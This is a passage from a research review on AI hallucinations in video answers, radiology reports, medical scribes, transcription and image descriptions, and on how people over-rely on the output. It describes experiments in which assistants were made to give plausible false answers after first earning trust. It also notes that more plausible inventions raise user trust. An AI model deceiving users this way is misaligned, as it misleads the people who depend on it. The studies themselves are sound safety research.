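In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) studied how often people go back to the input. They had 917 people answer questions about news and history videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each person did three rounds of three questions, and the answer to each question was in one of the videos. The videos lasted either less than a minute or between one and five minutes.

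The researchers randomly assigned people to have no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one. The assistant was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the videos. The deceptive version was helpful for two rounds, which gave people reason to trust it, and then gave plausible false answers in the third. Software recorded whether each participant played more than half of the video segment that contained the answer. The table shows the results for the longer videos.

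| Assistant | Correct after watching the relevant part, % | Correct without watching it, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 50 |
| Helpful | 93 | 85 |
| Deceptive | 81 | About 20 |

With the longer videos, people who had the deceptive assistant scored only about 5 points lower than people who had no assistant if they had watched the relevant part, but more than 30 points lower if they hadn't. With the short videos, the gaps were about 9 and 29 points. The larger gap affected many answers, because in the deceptive round people answered 45 per cent of the questions about short videos, and 60 per cent of those about longer ones, without watching the relevant part.

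Participants chose whether to watch the video, and those who did may also be more careful in other ways, so the table can't show exactly how much watching would have protected the others. The comparison between assistants is stronger because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

People's average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whichever assistant they had. It was slightly lower when they hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but having the deceptive assistant made almost no further difference. A person's confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to whether their answer came from the video or from a false report about it.

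Møller and colleagues used deliberately false answers in this experiment and did not separate inventions from misreadings. Many were probably misreadings by the region test, since each question asked about something in a video and the assistant described it incorrectly. Someone who hasn't watched the video can't tell the two apart. The participants were paid crowdworkers, who may be more willing than other people to let an AI do the task.

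### Summaries and buying

A summary can mislead without inventing anything if it leaves out complaints or changes the tone of a review. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects shoppers. Seventy people read either original customer reviews or AI-written summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*). They said they would buy the product 83.7 per cent of the time after reading a positive summary, compared with 52.3 per cent after reading an original review (Live Science, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*).

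The paper describes this as a 32 per cent increase in the likelihood of buying, but that is roughly the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60 per cent. Both figures apply only to summaries that the researchers selected for extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive.

Such extreme changes were rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 reviews of electronics. Depending on the model, between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. Positive reviews became neutral much more often, in 6 to 7 per cent of cases for three models and 21 per cent for the fourth. These summaries might therefore usually make people slightly less keen to buy. The models, which included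 GPT-3.5-turbo, are old.

The experiment is good evidence that a change of tone can affect what people say they would buy, but it provides little evidence about invented content. Live Science's headline refers to a "60% hallucination rate", which the article applies to questions about the products, but the figure comes from a separate task in which models judged whether news items from after their training were true.

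### Wrong answers and confidence

Most experiments on overreliance use wrong answers to questions that involve no image or document. They are still relevant, because a person who sees only the answer can't tell whether an error came from invented content, a misread input or missing knowledge.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The model giving advice, Step 3.5 Flash, had no film to examine and made up an answer nearly every time. The researchers chose this model and these questions so that following the advice could not count as sensible use of a reliable tool. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly, though all the newer models they tried failed on a question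 about a character's vehicle.

The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each participant got six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, people declined 36 per cent of the questions when they could not ask an AI and 6 per cent when they could. In the second, which used stored AI answers to avoid technical failures, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

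The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI, % | Declined, with AI, % | Correct, no AI, % | Correct, with AI, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (812 people) | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
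| | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or could have worked out. If the percentages are shares of all six questions, people with AI in the fourth experiment would have lost an average of about 36 cents each when money was at stake, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

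Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. People who declined a question also rated their confidence, presumably low, which could explain part of the gap. But even if all of them had chosen zero, the average for the remaining answers without AI would have been only about 36.

In the video experiment, by contrast, the assistant hardly changed people's confidence. Those participants could watch the video and were already very confident without an assistant. Most people were unsure about the film questions, so a fluent answer could raise their confidence much further.

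The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines results from different experiments. Its figures for people's willingness to say "I don't know", 44 and 3 per cent, come from the second experiment, while its confidence figures come from the third. In the third, far fewer people said "I don't know" even without AI, possibly because asking them for a confidence rating encouraged them to guess.

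Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles. In three experiments with 1,372 people, participants could consult a chatbot whose hidden instructions made it give either right or wrong answers. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it made them more confident even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more and those who scored lower on measures of reasoning ability and enjoyment of thinking.

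Neither set of experiments shows that relying on AI is a mistake in general. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a correct chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 points, while a faulty one lowered it by 15. If everyone relied on the chatbot to the same degree in both cases, using it would improve accuracy on average as long as it was right more than 15 / (25 + 15), or 37.5 per cent, of the time. The film experiments do not show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

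### What leads people to check

Money made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth film experiment, participants who could gain or lose money asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for those who couldn't. They also declined more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having AI would weaken money's effect on people's willingness to decline, but they found no evidence of this. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 42 per cent of the faulty advice when there were incentives, up from 20 per cent. Those with incentives also received feedback after each puzzle, so the money may not account for the whole change.

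Implausible answers also lead some people to check. In the video experiment, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9 per cent of questions about short videos when the assistant was helpful, and for 15.7 per cent when it was deceptive. For longer videos, which take more effort to search, the share rose only from 9.9 to 13.8 per cent. The extra checking took time, and people with the deceptive assistant were slightly slower on the short videos than people with no assistant.

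In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how the contents of an answer affect reliance. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with responses from a fictional model called Theta, and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources.

| Feature of the response | Reliance on correct answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
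|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Increased | Increased |
| Clickable sources | Increased, but by less | Decreased |

Explanations thus made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was true, except when the explanation contradicted itself. When it did, people relied on wrong answers less than they did with no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and because the contradictions arose naturally instead of being assigned at random, those three answers may have been less convincing for other reasons.

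These findings suggest that an explanation would be poor protection against a false finding in an image. A model that falsely reports pneumonia can also report a cloudy patch in the lung that isn't there, and the explanation will match the diagnosis. For a photograph, the closest equivalent to a clickable source might be a box around the region being described. A reader who opened the picture and saw only bare table inside a box labelled "fork" would easily spot the error.

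Sources help only if someone reads them correctly. *New sources of inaccuracy?* reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's article about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. A reader who saw only that there was a source would have been more misled than one who clicked on it. Kim and colleagues also found that people felt more confident when a response had sources, an explanation or both.

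Whether people check a chatbot's answer may depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong. Participants could use any other website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Some checked every answer, while others never checked. Prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, explained this difference better than the properties of the answers did. The researchers paid participants for each question they answered, apparently whether or not they were right, which gave them little reason to spend time checking.

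Half of the participants had a warm, friendly chatbot and half had a neutral one. Those with the warm chatbot agreed more often with its wrong answers. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong.

Participants who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This is a correlation, and people who think to ask a second chatbot may differ from others in many ways. The questions were also about published facts, which a second chatbot may have in its training data or can look up. To check a report about a photograph, the second model would need the image, and it might have the same biases as the first. If both tend to report a fork when they are shown a plate and a knife, their agreement adds little evidence that a fork is there.

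## Medical images, speech transcription and descriptions for blind users

People who act on an X-ray report, the notes from a doctor's appointment or a description of a photograph often can't check the text against the original image or recording. A family doctor may read the report without opening the X-ray, a clinic may not keep the recording of the appointment, and a blind person can't look at the photograph. Errors could cause serious harm in all three cases, but researchers have mostly counted errors in the text or wrong decisions in experiments, not how many people were harmed.

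### Invented content in radiology reports

Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one, so their reports contain words such as "unchanged". A model trained on these reports may use such words even when it has received only one image. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0 per cent of a model's reports referred to earlier reports that it had never received. The researchers then deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model. The invented references fell by 99.8 per cent, while the model's score for clinical findings fell by 4.0 per cent. This is unusually direct evidence that models learn to invent from training text that describes details missing from the model's input.

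Later models made the same mistake. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), radiologists found an average of 0.63 references to earlier scans per AI-generated report. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), a version of Google's MedGemma wrote that the fluid around one patient's lungs had increased and that another patient's catheter had not moved, though it had no earlier scans to compare. A doctor could check the patient's records for an earlier scan, but if there is one, nothing about the report will seem wrong. A doctor who believes that the fluid is increasing might change a treatment that is working.

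Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, compared reports by five specialised models with reports by radiologists, using chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three other radiologists rated every report without knowing who or what had written it. They recorded a hallucination if the report contained information that a single frontal X-ray could not provide, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a detail of the patient's history.

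| Source of the report | Hallucination, % of ratings | Serious miss, % of ratings | Acceptable with at most minor changes, % of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1 | 13.9 | 74.3 |
| AIRead | 0.3 | 5.3 | 84.5 |
| MedGemma | 5.4 | 16.8 | 71.4 |
| Lingshu | 11.0 | 43.0 | 41.1 |
| MedVersa | 12.3 | 25.9 | 63.7 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 65.6 |

AIRead did better than the radiologists on the last two measures, but the paper has two authors affiliated with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. A strike by trainee doctors had also increased the radiologists' workload for part of the period.

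The hallucination column leaves out false findings about the X-ray itself. Lim and colleagues checked the reports against same-day CT scans and found that AIRead had reported cloudy areas in the lungs of 65 of the 221 patients who had none. Under the region test, some of these would count as misreadings, for instance if the model mistook a blood vessel for disease.

Radiologists report false findings too. In a large study summarised in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers identified false findings in 11.3 per cent of ratings of AI reports and 9.7 per cent of ratings of radiologists' reports, and missed findings in 18.5 and 17.8 per cent. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), 12.3 per cent of AI reports and 11.0 per cent of the originals contained incorrect sentences, a difference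 that could be due to chance. The best specialised systems therefore seem to have error rates close to those of radiologists on chest X-rays.

General-purpose models have done much worse. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave 856 chest X-rays to six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. They report hallucinations in 62 to 82 per cent of answers, but they count omissions as hallucinations, and one of their three prompts invited speculation by asking for possible diagnoses.

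Their results for the 153 normal X-rays are easier to interpret, because there was no disease to omit. Gemini 3 Flash reported disease in 89.1 per cent of its answers about these images, and GPT-5.1 did so in 54.0 per cent. The speculative prompt can't explain all of this. Each prompt produced a third of the answers, so even if Gemini had invented disease in every answer to two of the prompts, it must have done so in at least about 67 per cent (3 × 89.1 − 200) of its answers to the third. This minimum applies to each prompt, including the simplest, a yes-or-no question about whether the X-ray showed a particular finding. Combining the votes of all six models reduced inventions by up to 85 per cent but increased omissions.

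Many invented findings may be harmless. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers added errors to radiology reports, intending every error to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know what had been added judged 71 per cent of the hallucinations insignificant. But Wang and Li warn that an invented pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, could lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube, although their study didn't involve treatment decisions.

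### What clinicians do with a wrong finding

A radiologist who has the image open can reject an invented finding, and several experiments have tested how often radiologists do so. Most used programs that mark suspicious areas or suggest a category, rather than programs that write reports. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text makes doctors rely on AI more, but it identified no studies that had tested this directly.

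In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Ten scans had a false AI mark. There were three radiologists at each level of experience, so each group made 30 judgements on the falsely marked areas.

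| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI | With AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Certified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Certified neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the changes among trainees were statistically significant. The false marks led them to recommend 12 more MRI scans, which would take up patients' time and worry them. But the AI also helped the trainees find all the real aneurysms, up from 69 per cent without it.

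Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. They would be relying on the AI without trusting it, and making them more sceptical would not prevent this.

In a larger experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

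| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right, % | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| High | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The gaps are very large, but they don't measure how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. The right suggestions presumably helped, and the mammograms with wrong ones may have been harder to read. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's accuracy before and after wrong AI feedback and found much smaller losses of 9.6 per cent for students and 4.3 per cent for qualified radiographers. The feedback as a whole, right and wrong, improved accuracy in both groups.

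A study led by Filippo Pesapane tested whether heatmaps of the areas that had influenced an AI's recommendation could keep radiologists from being misled by it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the altered ones in 36.1 per cent of cases. The rate was 41.7 per cent for the least experienced and 30.0 per cent for the most experienced. With the heatmaps, the overall rate fell to 17.8 per cent.

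Heatmaps may protect readers better than written explanations because they direct attention back to the image. However, the researchers altered the recommendations but apparently not the heatmaps, so a heatmap could conflict with its recommendation. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap may be consistent with the mistaken recommendation. The session with heatmaps also came last, so practice may have helped the readers.

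Experienced readers don't always follow an AI's false findings, and its omissions can do more damage. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the English breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Among healthy cases that the AI had falsely marked, the median share that readers correctly judged healthy rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the share they detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent.

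The AI's scores may explain the improvement on healthy cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram in which the AI had marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 10 and 35 per cent. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores could have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have found suspicious. A report that just states that there is a mass, without a score, would not have this effect.

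In routine practice, radiologists may be too sceptical of AI. In a Stockholm trial reported by DOTmed, two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. Clinicians called back 4.6 per cent of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2 per cent of those flagged by one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent) because the AI raised more false alarms.

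### What faster reports are worth

A late report can also harm a patient, so the time AI saves matters. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a model that drafted reports for radiologists in a group of 12 US hospitals. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds per X-ray. Other radiologists, who didn't know which reports had started as AI drafts, found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with AI and 16 of the 11,980 written without it.

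These radiologists had the X-ray in front of them and could remove anything the model had invented, so the results don't show what would happen if the drafts went straight to other doctors.

The researchers also had the model flag unexpected collapsed lungs. It flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and 56 of the flags were right. The flags were available a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team. The model missed nine of the 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent flag. Clinicians didn't receive the flags during the study, so nobody has yet measured whether the earlier warning benefits patients.

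### Invented sentences in transcripts

Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, sometimes writes sentences that nobody said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38 per cent of these inventions as harmful because they perpetuated violence, made up associations or implied false authority.

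These categories describe the invented text, not its effects. An invented threat in a research transcript might do no harm, but the same sentence in a police interview transcript could be disastrous. A reader could catch it by listening to the recording, but without the recording would have to notice that the speaker was unlikely to have said it.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Whisper hallucinated more often when recordings had long pauses or little vocal activity. This would be expected if Whisper relies more on its language prior when there is little speech to transcribe. People with aphasia often pause to search for words, so Whisper may add words they never said more often than it does for other speakers.

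Researchers have since tested Whisper on recordings with no speech, where any text in the transcript is an invention. In one such test, reported by Barański and colleagues in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3 per cent of the recordings. Common inventions included applause markers and phrases typical of subtitles. The researchers collected the most frequent ones into a list that software can use to find and delete them.

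The hallucination rate depends heavily on the recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9 per cent for the same version of Whisper on a different set, and reduced this to 27.3 per cent by adjusting the model's internal vectors, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other recognisers wrote text for 25 to 36 per cent of noise recordings, while the paper's own system did so for 4.5 per cent.

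Whisper's errors could also spread to other speech recognisers, since developers have trained some of them on its transcripts. But one of these, Distil-Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025).

### Notes from medical appointments

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's note. The doctor can correct the draft because they were at the appointment, but the next doctor to read the note probably wasn't there. If the note wrongly records that the patient has diabetes, the patient may be the only person besides the first doctor who can notice.

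In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues report on 31 doctors in California who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The doctors checked 356 of the 7,545 draft notes, usually within hours of the appointment. They found hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5 per cent) and omissions in 64 (18 per cent). They rated the hallucinations as serious more often, giving one of the two highest severity ratings to nine of the 41, compared with seven of the 64 omissions.

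Of the 356 drafts, 19 had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. If that rate held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have had one. The study doesn't show how many of these errors remained in the final notes. In a sample of 960 drafts, doctors left 15 per cent unedited. This may not have been careless, because they found nothing wrong with two-thirds of the drafts they checked.

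Rates per sentence look much lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent and omissions at a rate of 3.45 per cent. They judged 44 per cent of the hallucinations significant. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note would have a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.9853²⁰) of containing at least one hallucination.

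The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province had chosen 20 approved suppliers of AI scribes. Each supplier had submitted notes on the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals had found errors in the notes from all 20:

- Nine systems invented information. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy to the treatment plan, and there were also notes that recorded "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses.
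- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

A note that falsely records "no masses found" may be especially dangerous, because a later doctor could skip the examination, believing someone had already done it.

The figures are for systems, not individual notes. If every note had the same independent chance of containing an invention, nine systems out of 20 would correspond to about one note in four. But two simulated appointments are too few for a reliable estimate. The suppliers also produced the notes without supervision, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

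Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, responded to the audit by saying that the errors had come up in testing and that doctors make the final decisions, CP24 (2026) reported. But Ontario approved all 20 suppliers after the tests. Accuracy counted for only 4 per cent of a supplier's score, and a supplier could score zero on it and still pass. The scribes had no mandatory step for doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, and the auditor recommended adding one. None of this establishes that a patient was harmed.

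An AI scribe can also produce a false note without inventing anything, by repeating an interpreter's error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made 20 errors in simulated appointments. One scribe included 11 of them in its notes, and another included 12.

Doctors' own notes are also imperfect. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, one by AI and one by a doctor for the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40 against 34.6) and for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94), but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* adds that omissions are particularly common in existing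 intensive-care records. An AI scribe that sometimes invents a detail could therefore still leave the next doctor better informed, provided the doctor who was present removes the dangerous errors.

### Descriptions for blind and low-vision people

Blind and low-vision people were early adopters of AI tools and use them for everyday visual tasks. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) studied how blind people verify and contest the errors of tools such as Seeing AI and Be My Eyes. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) summarizes several studies of how people check descriptions. People learn which errors a tool tends to make and watch for them. They also notice when a description doesn't fit the situation, use their other senses, retake the photograph from another angle or against a different background, and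 run the same picture through several apps.

These checks work better for some errors than for others. A blind person sitting at the kitchen table can feel that there is no fork, but can't feel whether the cup is green or blue. If a friend sent the photograph, the person can neither touch the table nor retake the picture. Checking whether the description fits the situation does little to catch an invented fork, because a fork is plausible on a kitchen table.

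Comparing several descriptions exposes an invention only if at least one of them leaves it out. *Surfacing Variations* uses such comparisons to show people where the descriptions differ, so that they know which details to doubt. But Zheng and colleagues found that many inventions recur across descriptions of the same picture, so someone who compared just two might find the same invented fork in both and take that as confirmation.

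It is much easier to deal with a system that says it can't see something than with one that invents an answer. Suppose a blind person asks two apps to read 100 medicine labels, ten of which face away from the camera. Both apps read the 90 visible labels correctly, but the first invents text for the other ten, while the second says it can't see them. A sighted user would find the first app's ten false readings by glancing at the bottles, but a blind user would have to get all 100 checked. With the second app, the blind user would only have to turn ten bottles round and try again.

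The same applies when a finger covers the lens. A sighted person would see that the photograph was useless, but a blind person may depend on the app to report this. Some models have described blank images in detail.

An app can also be too cautious. If the second app also declined to read 30 of the visible labels, its user would have to turn or recheck 40 bottles. That extra work is reasonable for avoiding the wrong medicine, but probably not for choosing a shirt or finding out what is in a friend's holiday photograph. If the alternative is no description, most people would accept one that occasionally includes a surfboard that isn't there. For medicines, it is often better to compare the app with waiting for a sighted person, which is slower but may be much safer.

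## When errors lower trust and when they do not

People can rely on a system without trusting it, like the two radiologists who would follow up AI findings they doubted. An error can therefore change what people think of a system without changing how they use its output, or it can change both or neither.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, factory controls and other automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They connect it to reliance using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a person may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long.

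Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it works. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) call trust calibrated when the trustworthiness people perceive matches the system's actual trustworthiness. If a model describes 90 of 100 photographs without inventing anything, a user who expects about 90 such descriptions has calibrated trust. In Lee and See's terms, a user who expects 99 overtrusts the model, and one who expects 60 distrusts it.

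Trusting automation too much or too little can be harmful. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

A user's trust can match a model's average accuracy and still be wrong for particular kinds of claim. Suppose a model is right about 98 per cent of objects and 70 per cent of colours, and a user expects 84 per cent accuracy on both. This user will trust the model too little about objects and too much about colours. Lee and See say that such trust lacks functional specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the things the system does.

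### Noticing the error

Many papers state that unreliable output erodes trust. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) claims that "any mistake by the automation quickly erodes that trust". It cites a pilot who thought that pilots would probably turn off a ground-collision avoidance system after a single mistake. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests that repeated errors by language models might erode trust in AI, but it also found that its evaluators recognised errors less well as the answers became more plausible and fluent. An unrecognised error can't lower trust unless its consequences come to light later.

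Suppose a model writes 100 reports, ten of them contain an invention, and the user notices two. The user sees 98 reports that seem fine, although only 90 are. A second model puts an invention in only five of its 100 reports, but these are more obvious and the user notices four. The user sees 96 reports that seem fine, and so has reason to prefer the first model, even though it invents things twice as often. A developer who made inventions more plausible without making them rarer would therefore increase trust.

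The user could correct for this by working out what share of inventions they notice. Someone who notices one in five and has found two should expect about ten in total. But they would have to check a sample of reports thoroughly against the original images or recordings to learn that share.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured both whether people noticed errors and whether they trusted the model in the same experiment. The 800 participants each saw an image with a short scenario, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. In some cases the researchers had added an invented detail or a contradiction to the reasoning, or removed an important step. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar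 judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, % | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3 | 2.22 |

A third of the participants missed the hallucination, even though they could see the image and had to answer a question about errors. Trust was lowest for the two kinds of error that people noticed most. However, trust correlated much more strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) than with reporting an error (−0.45). People who like a conclusion may examine the reasoning less carefully, though these correlations can't establish that.

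People also reported errors in reasoning that had none, so a system can lose trust over mistakes it didn't make. If the same rates applied to 100 reports, ten of which contained an invention, readers would object to six or seven of the inventions and to about 14 of the 90 sound reports. Being asked about errors probably made participants more suspicious than ordinary readers are.

### How much one noticed error should matter

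A simple model of belief can show how far trust ought to fall. It treats a user's expectation as an imagined record of past successes and failures, which statisticians write as a Beta distribution. Beta(19, 1) represents 19 good reports and one bad one, so the user expects the next report to be good with a probability of 19/20, or 0.95. One noticed error adds a failure:

19 / (19 + 2) ≈ 0.905

The user then needs 19 more reports without a noticed error to get back to 0.95. The size of the drop depends on how much experience stands behind the expectation:

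| Starting belief | Equivalent experience | Expected reliability before | After one noticed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.9, 0.1) | 2 reports | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Beta(19, 1) | 20 reports | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Beta(190, 10) | 200 reports | 0.95 | 0.945 |

A single mistake should thus matter a great deal to a newcomer and very little to someone who has used the system for years.

The same calculation applies to the 100 reports above. A user who starts at Beta(19, 1) and notices two of the ten inventions adds 98 successes and two failures, which raises their expectation from 0.95 to 117/120, or 0.975. They trust the model more, although it was less reliable than they had expected. If they had noticed all ten, their expectation would have fallen to 109/120, or about 0.908. Noticing five would have left it at 0.95. Over a long period, trust falls only if users notice errors more often than they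 expected to.

Real people adjust more slowly than this. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar checking, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about images. For each of the ten items in a task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer, so nobody had to find errors on their own.

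Before each task, the researchers asked participants how their belief would change if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. From the replies they estimated S₀, the amount of experience that each person's starting belief was worth. The expected change after answer number t is then

change = (outcome − expected reliability) / (S₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the user with Beta(19, 1), S₀ is 20, and a wrong first answer gives (0 − 0.95)/21, or about −0.045. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but by only about 0.52 of the calculated amount. At that rate, the user's expectation would fall from 0.95 to about 0.926 instead of 0.905.

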